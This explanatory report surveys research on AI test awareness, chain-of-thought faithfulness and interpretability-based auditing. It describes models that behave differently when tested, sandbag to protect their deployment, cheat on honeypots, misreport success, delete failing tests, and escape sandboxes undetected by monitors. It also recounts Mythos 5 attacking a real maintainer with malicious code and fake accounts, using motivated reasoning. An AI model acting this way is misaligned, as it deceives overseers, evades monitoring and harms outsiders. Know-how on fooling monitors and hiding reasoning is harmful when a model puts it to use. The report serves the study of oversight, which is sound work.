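1. They generated about 164,000 documents describing a fictional family of models that add the symbol § to their answers whenever they believe they are being tested. They trained the model on these documents.
2. They trained it further on examples of its own outputs, after another model had removed the discussion of tests from the reasoning. The § stayed in the final answer.

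The finished model rarely wrote about being tested, but its answers still contained the symbol §. On MMLU, a set of exam-style questions, § appeared in 99.7% of answers when the system prompt told the model that it belonged to the fictional family. On ordinary conversations between people and chatbots, the rate was 14.8%.

Donnelly and colleagues then tried to predict the symbol from activations recorded before the model printed it. They used ten linear probes, which test for a particular direction in the activations, and 22 readouts from a technique that translates activations into likely words. They also used "activation oracles", copies of the model trained to answer questions about activations. None of these methods consistently did better than chance.

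This is a reason to be cautious about Anthropic's 43%, which also relies on internal readouts, though the models were different and Anthropic's tools may work better. One limitation of the experiment is that the researchers built all their tools on the original Qwen model, and the later training may have changed how the model represents tests. Another is that the model recognised exam questions much more readily than safety tests. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, it printed § in only 5% of answers, but in 94.3% when the system prompt said it was being evaluated. A tool that could predict the symbol might therefore have been detecting exam questions, which are not the main safety concern.

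### Does recognising a test change what a model does?

The main complaint in cheema's post is that Anthropic reported how often awareness affected a choice, but said little or nothing about whether it made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Readers therefore can't correct the audit results for this effect.

An audit's overall misbehaviour rate can differ greatly from the rate in situations the model doesn't recognise as tests. Suppose an audit finds misbehaviour in 1% of transcripts, and the model recognised 43% of the situations as tests. If recognition suppressed all misbehaviour, the rate among the other 57% was 0.01 / 0.57, or about 1.8%. If the model had instead recognised 96% of them, the rate among the other 4% would be 0.01 / 0.04, or 25%. But if all the misbehaviour occurred in situations the model recognised as tests, the rate among the others was zero.

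Some experiments have found that awareness of being tested improves behaviour. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, describes a test in which researchers edited a model's reasoning. The model took covert actions more often when they removed passages about being evaluated, and less often when they inserted such passages from other transcripts. The effect was clear but partial, and the speaker could only guess why it wasn't complete. One possibility was that the model still recognised the test to some extent after the visible text was deleted.

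In another LessWrong post, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (November 2026) gave a newer model, Claude Fable 5.2, a honeypot, which is a task that offers a tempting way to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% with one line added at the start of the prompt, "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour". The same line made little difference to Fable 5.1, whose cheating rate fell from 57% to 53%.

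On a wider set of honeypots, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs, compared with about 30% for Opus 5.5, the next best model. But Fable 5.2 seemed about as bad as Opus 5.5 when peralice looked at other kinds of misbehaviour, such as lying about a solution or exploiting a weak grader. An operator who saw only the honeypot results might have concluded that Anthropic had largely solved the problem, which is close to the pattern described in the indistinguishability argument. The work took only a couple of days, though, and peralice calls it very tentative. The experiment with the extra line used a single task.

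Tests can also make models look less safe than they are. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) studied how OpenAI's agents respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks, comparing safety tests with similar decisions in real use. All six models did worse in the tests.

Hsu and Arnesen also found that telling a model only that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the test's correct objective improved its results substantially, and telling it an incorrect one made them substantially worse. The models with the largest gaps between tests and real use also stated a wrong objective most often. A model that thinks a test measures persistence, for example, might continue despite a warning it would otherwise respect.

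This may also help explain the Fable 5.2 result, since the added line mentioned both a benchmark and what it measured. Varying the two separately would show which mattered.

Believing that it is being tested can also make a model behave much worse. In July 2026, AISI gave Mythos 5 a security exercise in which it had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations. AISI (2026) found that in the worst case the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. AISI reported no real-world harm.

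Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reran the exercise in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its justifications were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies. They advise testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation. Otherwise, testers could dismiss almost any failure as the model playing along with a simulation.

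Some models misbehave even in tests they clearly recognise as tests. The post *where we are on evaluation awareness* describes tests of Meta's Muse Spark by Apollo, an organisation that looks for deceptive behaviour in models. In its reasoning, Muse Spark named Apollo and called the scenarios "classic alignment honeypots". It still took covert actions and deliberately underperformed to avoid losing its chance of deployment.

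When a model recognises a test, this can also distort measurements of its ability. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes a test of how well models find obscure information on the web. In some cases, Opus 4.6 worked out which benchmark it was taking and decrypted the answers, so its score reflected more than its skill at searching.

The earlier studies that Donnelly and colleagues review also had mixed results. In one experiment, the size and direction of the effect varied between models. In another, adding or removing statements about being tested had at most a small effect on the answers of open reasoning models. The evidence therefore doesn't support a standard correction, such as assuming that real failure rates are always higher than measured ones.

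This makes progress hard to interpret. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) explains that when a company calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means the model did better on tests that somebody built. Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 in the reruns of the AISI exercise, but according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether the cause was better training or greater awareness of being evaluated.

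### Making tests more informative

The most direct remedy is to make tests look like real use. The insurer could mix old claims into the assistant's live queue, in the usual format, and discard the recommendations. As long as the claims contain no outdated details, the assistant has little evidence that it is being tested.

This is harder for agents, which can inspect their surroundings. AIAIAI.FYI advises developers to give test environments realistic data and tool responses, because inconsistencies can reveal the test. But a test of dangerous behaviour has to be fake in some respect, or it could hurt people. AISI gave Mythos 5 internet access in its security tests, but no longer gives models that access as standard. The restriction protects outsiders, but it probably gives models another clue that they are being tested.

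Testers can also measure how much a model's behaviour depends on recognising a test. They can run the same task with and without a statement that it is a test, as peralice did, and vary the stated purpose, as Hsu and Arnesen did. This requires no access to the model's internals. However, the model may not treat these statements as true, and an assurance that a situation is real may itself suggest a test.

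Developers with access to a model's weights can also try activation steering towards "deployment". Donnelly and colleagues describe a model that other researchers had trained to add type hints (notes about the kind of data a program handles) to its Python code only during evaluations. Steering made it add them less often. However, steering can also damage other abilities, and without a reliable detector a tester can't easily confirm that the model no longer recognises the test.

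Records of real use avoid the problem of artificial tests. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 sessions in which people used coding agents for their own work. About 2% contained a severe case of an agent misrepresenting its success, and a similar share contained a severe case of an agent evading monitoring. In one session, an agent said it had converted a set of software tests, but it had deleted one it couldn't get to work.

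Two per cent of 8,600 is about 170 sessions, so this method works well for fairly common problems but not for very rare ones. It finds failures only after the agent has done the damage, and someone has to judge each session without an answer key. Hsu and Arnesen combine the two kinds of evidence by comparing tests with similar decisions in real use, and OpenAI has started to track the difference. A small difference would make OpenAI's other test results easier to trust, at least for the kinds of decision compared.

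A more speculative proposal is to keep models from learning about tests. Cam (2026), in *Models probably should not know so much about how we train*, suggests removing descriptions of specific tests, training environments and oversight methods from training text. Muse Spark's ability to name Apollo shows that models pick up such details. Cam says that the case for filtering still rests heavily on intuition and conceptual arguments. Filtering also would not remove any clues in the test itself.

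Developers could instead accept that models will recognise tests and train them to behave the same way regardless. Anthropic takes this approach in its published principles for Claude, as cheema notes. Under these principles, Claude may point out that it might be in a test, but should act as if the consequences could be real. To find out whether the training worked, Anthropic still has to observe Claude when it doesn't think it is being tested.

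## Does a model's written reasoning show how it reached its decision?

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A faithful chain of thought names the factors that caused the output, but experiments since 2023 have found that models often leave such factors out. An operator who doubts a test's results may therefore not find the explanation by reading it. If the assistant refused the burst pipe claim because of the postcode, for example, its reasoning might not mention the postcode. Investigators still rely heavily on the text, including in the case of Claude Mythos 5's attack on a real software project.

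### An output that the model reads back

A model's written reasoning is part of its output. The model generates it token by token, using the same weights as for the final answer, and nothing in that process checks the text against the activations behind it. Training on human writing teaches a model what explanations look like, and later training often rewards correct answers, but neither directly rewards an accurate account of the model's own computation.

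Unlike a final answer, however, the reasoning becomes part of what the model reads before it continues. If r is the reasoning, a is the answer and C is the prompt, the probability of producing both is:

p(r, a | C; weights) = p(r | C; weights) × p(a | C, r; weights)

The last term contains r, so the reasoning can change the answer. This is useful because a model has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps it can carry out in sequence before it produces a token. Once it has written down an intermediate result, it can start the next step from there.

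Suppose the insurer's assistant has to add up invoices for 1,840, 2,310 and 675 and subtract an excess of 250. It writes that the total is 4,825 and recommends paying 4,575. An experimenter could stop the model after it writes the total, change 4,825 to 4,285 and let it continue. If it now recommends 4,035, the answer depended on the written total. If it still recommends 4,575, it didn't rely on that line, and the working may be an explanation added to an answer it had already reached.

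Reasoning that affects the answer can still omit something that influenced it. For example, a southern postcode might make the assistant more likely to write that the plumber's report lacks detail, and that sentence might then lead it to refuse the claim. Deleting the sentence would change the decision, so the reasoning is part of the cause. But a reader wouldn't learn about the postcode's effect, which came earlier, through p(r | C; weights). Each extra token also gives the model more computation, whatever its content, so in principle the model can work out one thing while writing about another.

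### The hint experiment

Researchers usually don't know what caused a model's answer, which makes it hard to tell whether an explanation is faithful. The hint experiment gets around this by planting a cause:

1. Ask a multiple-choice question and record the answer.
2. Ask it again with a cue that points to a different option, such as a remark that the user thinks the answer is C.
3. Keep the cases in which the model switches to that option.
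4. Read the reasoning in those cases and count how often it mentions the cue.

The method goes back to *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, by Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023). In one version, they gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 worked examples in which the correct option was always (A), and the models began to favour (A) on new questions. Across 13 reasoning tasks, the cues lowered accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points. One question asked whether it was plausible that the footballer Wayne Rooney "shot from outside the eighteen". The model correctly said yes without the cue, but said no when the cue was added, explaining that the phrase is not common in soccer and that "eighteen" probably refers to a yard line, as in American football or golf. Of the 426 explanations the researchers read for answers that followed a cue, only one mentioned the cue.

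Developers have since trained models to reason at length before they answer. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic tested two such models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, using six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. Both mentioned hints less often on harder questions. Explanations that left out the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so lack of space wasn't the reason. Chen and colleagues also trained a model on tasks with a shortcut that earned the reward without solving the problem. The model learned to take the shortcut almost every time, but in most of these tasks its reasoning mentioned the shortcut less than 2% of the time.

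How much a rate of 25% matters depends on whether someone reads one explanation or many. Suppose the insurer's assistant uses the postcode in 20% of its decisions, mentions it in a quarter of those, and never mentions it otherwise. If an explanation doesn't mention the postcode, the chance that the postcode mattered is:

(0.2 × 0.75) / (0.2 × 0.75 + 0.8) ≈ 16%

That is barely lower than the 20% the insurer started with, so a single explanation provides little reassurance. But if the insurer read the reasoning for 20 decisions in which the postcode mattered, the chance of finding no mention of it would be 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%, assuming the omissions are independent. Reading a lot of a model's reasoning can therefore reveal a common bias even if the model is fairly unfaithful. This doesn't work if the model almost never mentions the factor. At the rate of one in 426 that Turpin and colleagues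 found, the chance of finding no mention in 200 such decisions would still be 63%.

Hint experiments can also make a model look less faithful than it is, because models sometimes change their answers when asked again. If 30% of answers switch to the hinted option with the hint and 5% do so without it, about one in six of the switches may have had nothing to do with the hint, and reasoning that didn't mention it would be accurate in those cases. Chen and colleagues adjusted their figures for this. Another problem is harder to fix. A model can follow a hint with almost no work and without writing anything down, so the experiments test written reasoning on a task that hardly requires it.

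*Monitoring Monitorability* uses a wider set of tests. Some change the prompt, as the hint experiment does, while others check whether the reasoning reveals the process the model followed or a property of its output. The models were generally but not perfectly "monitorable", and longer reasoning usually made them more so. Chen and colleagues found that less faithful explanations were longer, but both findings can be true because they compared individual explanations from the same model, whereas the newer result is about models reasoning for longer in general. A long explanation can elaborately justify a hinted answer and still give a reader more clues than a short one.

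In 2026, AISI tested whether models could leave specified content out of their reasoning when told to. Recent models did this better than earlier ones but still found it hard to keep up over tens of thousands of words, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). AISI did not measure how often models do this in ordinary use. The hint experiments suggest that models also leave things out without being told to. Researchers can also train models to give false explanations, which makes auditing harder still.

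### How Mythos 5 justified its actions

The security exercise that AISI ran in July 2026 was a more realistic example of the decisions that worry safety researchers than exam questions with hints. UK AISI's *Incident Report* explains that AISI had switched off some safety filters for the exercise. Seven models did 122 runs in total, and XenoSpectrum reports that Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions that AISI found. When Mythos 5 attacked the software project, its reasoning described the maintainer, who had nothing to do with the exercise, as a simulated persona.

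Järviniemi and colleagues tested whether the reason the model gave for its behaviour was the real one. During long tasks, software periodically replaces a model's history with a summary so that the prompt doesn't get too long. The researchers took a summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person and the internet was real. They then either let the model continue the task in a simulation, for up to 50 turns, or asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the exercise. If the model attacked because it thought the maintainer was simulated, correcting that mistake should have stopped it.

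The added information changed the model's answers but not its actions. With about four additions on average, Mythos 5 began to say more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. With all 16, it still attacked in every run that the researchers observed. They then added a section to the summary that told it not to attack, and it went ahead in 3 of 25 runs. An explicit ban therefore worked most of the time, where evidence about who would be harmed had not. (With only 25 runs, the true rate of attack despite the ban could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%.)

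Järviniemi and colleagues also listed 15 kinds of argument in the model's reasoning that they considered clearly invalid. For example, the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, and Mythos 5 often concluded from this that the maintainer was an AI agent. A human developer who uses such an assistant would have the same file, so it is no evidence either way. All the invalid arguments they found supported the view that the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5 used them more often than less capable Anthropic models did, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them. It also became more likely to call the maintainer simulated as the task went on, although the evidence didn't support this.

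The researchers call this "motivated reasoning", meaning that the model's reasoning was biased towards conclusions that let it finish its task. They suspect the cause is training that favours completing tasks, but they had no information about Anthropic's training and describe their evidence on this point as indirect. They counted the invalid arguments in the model's answers to direct questions, and they found similar ones in a preliminary look at its written reasoning.

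Asking a model directly about harm makes it consider harm, which it may never have done while working, so Mythos 5 may have carried on without knowing that it was hurting people. Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of the runs with an attack contained any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. The results also depended on the exact question. Six of the seven models in the experiment frequently attacked in situations where, when asked, they said that an attack would harm real people. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap between answers and actions in just three models: Mythos 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5.

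Whichever explanation is right, a model's stated judgement was a poor guide to what it would do. If the insurer asked its assistant whether postcodes affect claims, a version that follows the postcode rule might answer no, sincerely or not. The insurer would learn more by changing the postcode in a real file and checking whether the decision changes.

### Where the two investigations agree and differ

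Anthropic published its own assessment of the incident on the same day as AISI. XenoSpectrum compared the two and found that they agree on the main facts: Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model, and newer models showed far less of this behaviour. Anthropic considered the incident about as serious as the Mythos 5 incident it had investigated in September, but thought the model had strayed slightly less from its task this time because the model had tried permitted methods first.

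There is disagreement over whether better training or greater awareness of tests explains the improvement. Järviniemi and colleagues ran 100 further simulated scenarios, and the possibility of an alignment test appeared in Mythos 5's reasoning in only 2% of its runs. It appeared much more often in the reasoning of newer Claude models. AISI noticed the problem through the written reasoning, but that reasoning can't establish which explanation is correct.

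The agreement between the two reports is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the two organisations shared transcripts and discussed their findings as they worked, and Anthropic was assessing its own product. AISI is giving the transcripts to METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, for an independent review.

Investigators did not need to look inside the model to find the gap between answers and actions or the pattern of invalid arguments. The internal readouts from the September incident, in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), had provided only weak evidence. In both cases, investigators learned more by editing the text the model received and running the model again. This method is external, but it requires access to the model's full reasoning, which many operators lack because developers often show customers only a summary.

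### What investigators still learn from it

Järviniemi and colleagues acknowledge that they have no clear way to verify a model's reasoning or its answers to questions. They nevertheless call the written reasoning "crucial" to understanding the incident at all. Their 100 scenarios show why. Each gave the model a simulated security challenge, and the researchers recorded whether it attempted the final step of an attack on an outsider. When a model stopped short, they noted the main reason it wrote down:

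| Model | Attempted the final step | Main written reason for stopping |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

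A grader that checked only for completed attacks would have given GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 the same perfect score. Their written reasoning suggests that GPT-5.5 might have attacked if it had been easier, and the replications of the original incident support this. The replications began with the attack nearly ready, so most of the practical obstacles had been removed. GPT-5.5 frequently went ahead in these runs, while Opus 5.5 never attacked, though it may partly have been reacting to signs of a test. The written reasons were only a rough guide, because many runs contained a mixture of them, but they helped to distinguish two models with the same score.

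Reading the reasoning also helps to catch misbehaviour as it happens. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell what an AI system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. Often a second model monitors the first. According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability*, a monitor that sees only actions and final outputs does far worse than one that reads the reasoning.

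Models may also be getting harder to monitor by their actions alone. In another AISI experiment, models tried to escape a simulated sandbox, a restricted environment, while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. 凤凰网科技 reports that in the weakest sandbox, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped undetected in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped undetected in about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught almost all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions. The experiment doesn't show how many of the missed escapes a monitor would have caught by reading the reasoning.

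A model's written reasoning can help a monitor, but it can also mislead it, as it would have in the September incident. One precaution would be to run two monitors, one that reads the reasoning and one that doesn't, and investigate when either raises an alarm. This would produce more false alarms, but the second monitor could still catch an action when a bad argument in the reasoning misleads the first.

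*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper by researchers from several AI companies and research groups, recommends monitoring written reasoning alongside other safety methods, while accepting that some misbehaviour will get through. Taylor, an AISI researcher who worked on the Mythos 5 investigation, wrote in a personal comment that people can usually catch AI systems that deliberately do something bad, either by reading their reasoning or because the systems admit it. Taylor also expects the basis for this kind of oversight to weaken unless someone intervenes.

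### Solving problems without written working

The best argument for trusting written reasoning is that models need it for hard problems. A model can follow a hint without writing anything, but it has to write out its working to do a long calculation or plan a complicated operation. A monitor can then read that working unless the model has found a way to disguise it. The argument weakens as models learn to do more without writing.

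Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures how much models can do without reasoning in writing. It tested 14 models on 43 sets of tasks and estimated, for each model, how long people typically take to do tasks that the model gets right half the time. For GPT-5.5, this was about three minutes, and the figure for frontier models has doubled roughly every year since 2019. Redwood Research suggests that AI companies should track this figure because it gives a lower bound on how much a model could work out without revealing anything to a monitor.

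AISI reported in December 2026 that newer models solve harder problems without written working than earlier ones did. According to 凤凰网科技, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, whereas the earlier models that AISI tested had managed only problems of about six minutes. That is nearly three doublings, though the figures aren't comparable with Redwood Research's, which cover many kinds of task besides mathematics. In the full report on AISI's tests, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

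Agents now do work that would take a person a day or more, so they probably still need written reasoning for much of it. But the decision an operator cares about may be a tiny part of the task. The insurer's assistant might need written reasoning to add up a long list of invoices but none to prefer a northern postcode. Mythos 5 wrote a great deal during its attack, yet assuming that a stranger is part of the exercise takes only a moment. Monitors that read reasoning are therefore better suited to catching a plan with many steps than a bias that acts in a single step.

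## Do auditors who can look inside a model find more?

A bias that acts in a single step may leave no trace in a model's written reasoning, so it is an obvious target for tools that read weights or activations. Researchers often test these tools in auditing games, where one team trains a model to have a hidden flaw and other teams try to find it without being told what it is. The tools have helped in some of these games, but in one of the largest comparisons, the best tools that don't look inside the model did better.

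In a well-known early auditing game, the teams with more access did better. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, trained a model to seek high scores from the programs that graded it during training, even by exploiting their mistakes, and to hide that it was doing so. Four teams then tried to find this objective. The three that had the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only exchange messages with the model, did not.

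This suggests that access matters, but it doesn't show which kind. The successful teams could search the training data as well as look inside the model, and they also used carefully designed prompts. Two benchmarks published in 2026 measure the value of internal tools separately from these other advantages.

### What the tools read

A linear probe is the simplest internal tool. It multiplies each number in an activation by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant:

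score = w · h + b

Here h is the activation, w is the probe's weights and b is the constant. If the activation is (2, 1), the weights are (1, −1) and the constant is −0.5, the score is 0.5. A score above zero means the probe has detected the property. Researchers train the weights on labelled examples, such as honest and dishonest answers, so they have to know which property they are looking for. Probes take little enough compute to run on every output.

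A sparse autoencoder doesn't need a target chosen in advance. It rewrites each activation as a sum of a few "features" from a large dictionary:

activation ≈ s₁ × f₁ + s₂ × f₂ + …

Each f is a feature's fixed direction, and each s is that feature's strength, which is zero for most features. Another model usually labels the features from the texts that activate them. The labels can be wrong, and the sum never reproduces the activation exactly.

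Gradient attribution measures how sensitive a decision is to each part of the input. An auditor takes the difference between the model's scores for two answers, such as "pay" and "refuse", and calculates how much that difference would change if the numbers representing one part of the input changed slightly. If the difference is much more sensitive to the postcode than to the photographs, the decision probably depends more on the postcode.

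Natural-language readers are tools that turn a model's activations into text, either by answering questions about them (activation oracles) or by describing them (natural-language autoencoders). The text can be false, as Anthropic warned when it used such a tool on Claude Mythos 5.

Finding information in a model's activations doesn't show that the model used it. The insurer's assistant has to read the postcode even if it bases its decision only on the documents, so a probe might detect "northern" in both versions of the assistant. A gradient is more relevant to the insurer's question because it measures the postcode's effect on the decision.

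### Fifty-six models with something to hide

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, an open model. One version flatters the user, another subtly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and a third gives only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic. They planted each behaviour in two ways, by training on conversations that demonstrated it or on documents that described it. They then trained the models not to admit to the behaviour, again in two ways, which made 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

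The auditor was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It investigated one model at a time, then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. A run succeeded if any guess was right. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each of 13 tool configurations, for about 11,600 runs in total. In the first configuration, it could only chat with the model and set its system prompt. The other 12 each added one tool.

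| Tool added to ordinary chat | Type | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | External | 35.5% |
| Raw text for the model to continue, with generated prompts | External | 58.0% |
| Having the model write the user's messages, with generated prompts | External | 53.2% |
| Writing the start of the model's reply, with generated prompts | External | 51.6% |
| The same three techniques without generated prompts | External | 34.5–35.0% |
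| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing program | External | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | Internal | 22.3% |

The three best tools all worked from outside the model. Each puts the model in an unusual position, where its output may include things it has learned to leave out when it replies as an assistant. But these tools added nothing until a second model generated varied prompts for them.

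There were five internal tools: two kinds of activation steering, a sparse autoencoder, an activation oracle and the "logit lens", which translates activations from a middle layer into likely words. Their average effect depended on how the researchers had trained the model:

| How the behaviour was planted | How the model learned not to confess | Effect of adding an internal tool |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Examples of concealment | Success rose from 40.2% to 46.9% |
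| Conversations | Examples of concealment | Little change, at about 34% |
| Documents | Examples of concealment and penalties for confessing | Success fell by 3.5 points |
| Conversations | Examples of concealment and penalties for confessing | Success fell by 3.8 points |

The success of external tools also depended on how the models were trained. Giving the model raw text to continue, with generated prompts, succeeded in 86.6% of runs on the models in the first row, probably because those models had learned the behaviour from documents and the tool made them write more. On the models in the last row, no tool of either kind improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points, and nine of the 12 made the agent less successful. Nobody knows which row is most like a flaw that arises by accident, so 58.0% is not a reliable estimate of the success rate on a real model.

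Some tools made a large difference for particular behaviours. One model expressed scepticism about AI regulation, but only when it discussed specific laws. With chat alone, the agent identified this in one of 16 runs. A sparse autoencoder raised the figure to eight by showing features related to AI governance, and an activation oracle raised it to 14. Two of the external tools raised it to 15. No internal tool helped with the model that flattered Anthropic's staff. When the agent had that model write the user's messages, the model wrote as users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the agent then identified the flattery.

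### Why good evidence didn't always help

Several tools gave the agent useful evidence without making it more successful. Sheshadri and colleagues call this a "tool-to-agent gap" and give three explanations.

Sometimes the agent hardly used the tool. It never tried plain text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it. Other tools distracted it. Steering a model towards honesty often made the model confess to faults it didn't have, and the agent then spent its time on those. In other cases the agent saw the right evidence but drew no conclusion from it. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that only produced the answers the tests expected. The sparse autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent went on asking general questions about puzzles and code. The agent could also misread external evidence.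 Petri's summaries described a model that grew more and more enthusiastic during a conversation, and the agent mistook this for flattery.

A more capable agent might close some of this gap, since Haiku 4.5 was a small model even when the researchers chose it. The external tools also had an advantage, because the agent could direct the generated prompts with a hint, whereas the sparse autoencoder, activation oracle and logit lens all worked from the same 50 generic prompts. The researchers tested only one added tool at a time, so the results don't show how well a combination would work.

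"External" here also includes kinds of access that many operators don't have. A company that uses a closed model through a chat service may be unable to give the model raw text to continue or to write the start of its reply.

### When a model won't explain itself

An auditor who can learn a model's rule by asking has little use for tools that look inside the model. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) therefore controlled how models explained their own rules. They trained 720 copies of a small model, Gemma-2-2B, to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from ten named facts. Each copy followed a hidden rule that used one to four of those facts. A third of the copies learned to explain their true rule, a third were not trained to explain their decisions, and a third learned to cite a false rule based on other facts.

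The auditor, a pair of language models, saw ten decisions and in most conditions one further piece of evidence. It had to work out the rule and predict the model's other decisions. These are the percentages it predicted correctly:

| Evidence besides the ten decisions | No trained explanation | True explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
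| Simple gradient attribution | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Relevance patching, a refined gradient method | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing, which maps chains of features | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

When the model explained itself truthfully, asking it worked at least as well as any internal tool. Otherwise, gradient methods added roughly 3 to 5 percentage points. The sparse autoencoder, circuit tracing and the logit lens gave no reliable benefit. (The margin of error on each figure is about two points.)

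To find out why, Zhong and colleagues used each tool's output to score the importance of each fact, then checked what the scores depended on. Whether a fact was part of the hidden rule explained about 56% of the variation in scores from relevance patching, but 2% or less in scores from the sparse autoencoder and logit lens. Several of the scores from those last two tools depended mainly on which fact was being scored, such as the colour or the brand. These tools showed what question the model was considering but not how it reached the answer.

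The prediction scores understate how well gradients identify the relevant facts. Without a trained explanation, relevance patching raised a combined measure of how many relevant facts the auditor found and how many irrelevant ones it avoided by 16.8 points out of 100. Predicting decisions is harder because the auditor also needs the exact thresholds, such as how old a car has to be. The insurer would benefit a lot from learning just that the postcode mattered.

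An external method came close to matching the gradients when it was told that the rule was a decision tree. This simple program found trees that fitted the ten decisions and let them vote. It scored 78.5% on the models with false explanations, almost the same as relevance patching. Auditors of real models rarely know what form the rule takes. But the experiment also restricted the external auditor to ten decisions on random inputs. An auditor who could choose the inputs could change one fact at a time, as the insurer could with the postcode. Zhong and colleagues leave testing this for future work.

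They also proved a limit on how much internal evidence can help an ideal auditor, who makes the best possible prediction from the decisions seen so far, the model's explanation and the new input. A tool's output can improve that prediction only if it contains extra information about the model's next answer. The gain is at most the square root of half that extra information, measured in nats (units based on natural logarithms), so 0.005 nats can add at most five percentage points. This explains why a truthful explanation leaves less for internal tools to contribute. It doesn't establish how much of the available gain a real auditor will get.

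Zhong and colleagues also had an AI research agent try to improve the auditor. The agent tested 78 versions in about 25 hours and gained one or two points over relevance patching, but found no new kind of useful signal.

### Telling flawed models from harmless ones

Every model in AuditBench had a planted behaviour, so an agent was not penalised for suspecting all of them. Real auditors also have to clear harmless models. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested this with sandbagging, where a model hides an ability by performing badly on purpose. One team prepared five models, some of which sandbagged on certain tests. The others performed normally, but the team gave them odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to confuse the auditors.

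The auditors lost, classifying only one of the five models correctly using transcripts, prompts and probes. They wrongly suspected all three harmless models. The probes did better than transcripts and prompts, and correctly signalled deception in one sandbagging model, but the odd habits also triggered the probes. The auditors had trouble deciding which signals to trust.

In a second phase the auditors could also train the models, and they classified two of the five correctly. Training on a single correct answer from the test restored the sandbagging models' full performance. But it sometimes improved harmless models as well, so it was better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it. The game included only five models and one team of auditors, too few to estimate error rates. Its designers were also trying to defeat the auditors, so an accidental flaw might be easier to find.

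A flaw that appears only in rare circumstances is especially hard to find from outside the model. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, found that black-box auditors missed narrow planted loyalties unless they knew whom the model favoured.

### Do results on planted flaws carry over to natural ones?

Training a model on a narrow set of examples can leave unusually clear traces in its activations. Internal tools may therefore work better on planted flaws than on behaviour that nobody planted. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, using thousands of surprising behaviours that an AI investigator found in models' ordinary responses.

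For each behaviour, the investigator edited the prompt and sampled new responses to see which edits changed the behaviour. In one case, Gemma-3-27B had to explain a program containing the function randomNum(max, min). It gave the wrong range for the function's results in 26 of 30 responses. When the investigator renamed the two parameters "a" and "b", the error appeared in one of 30, so the original names had evidently caused the error.

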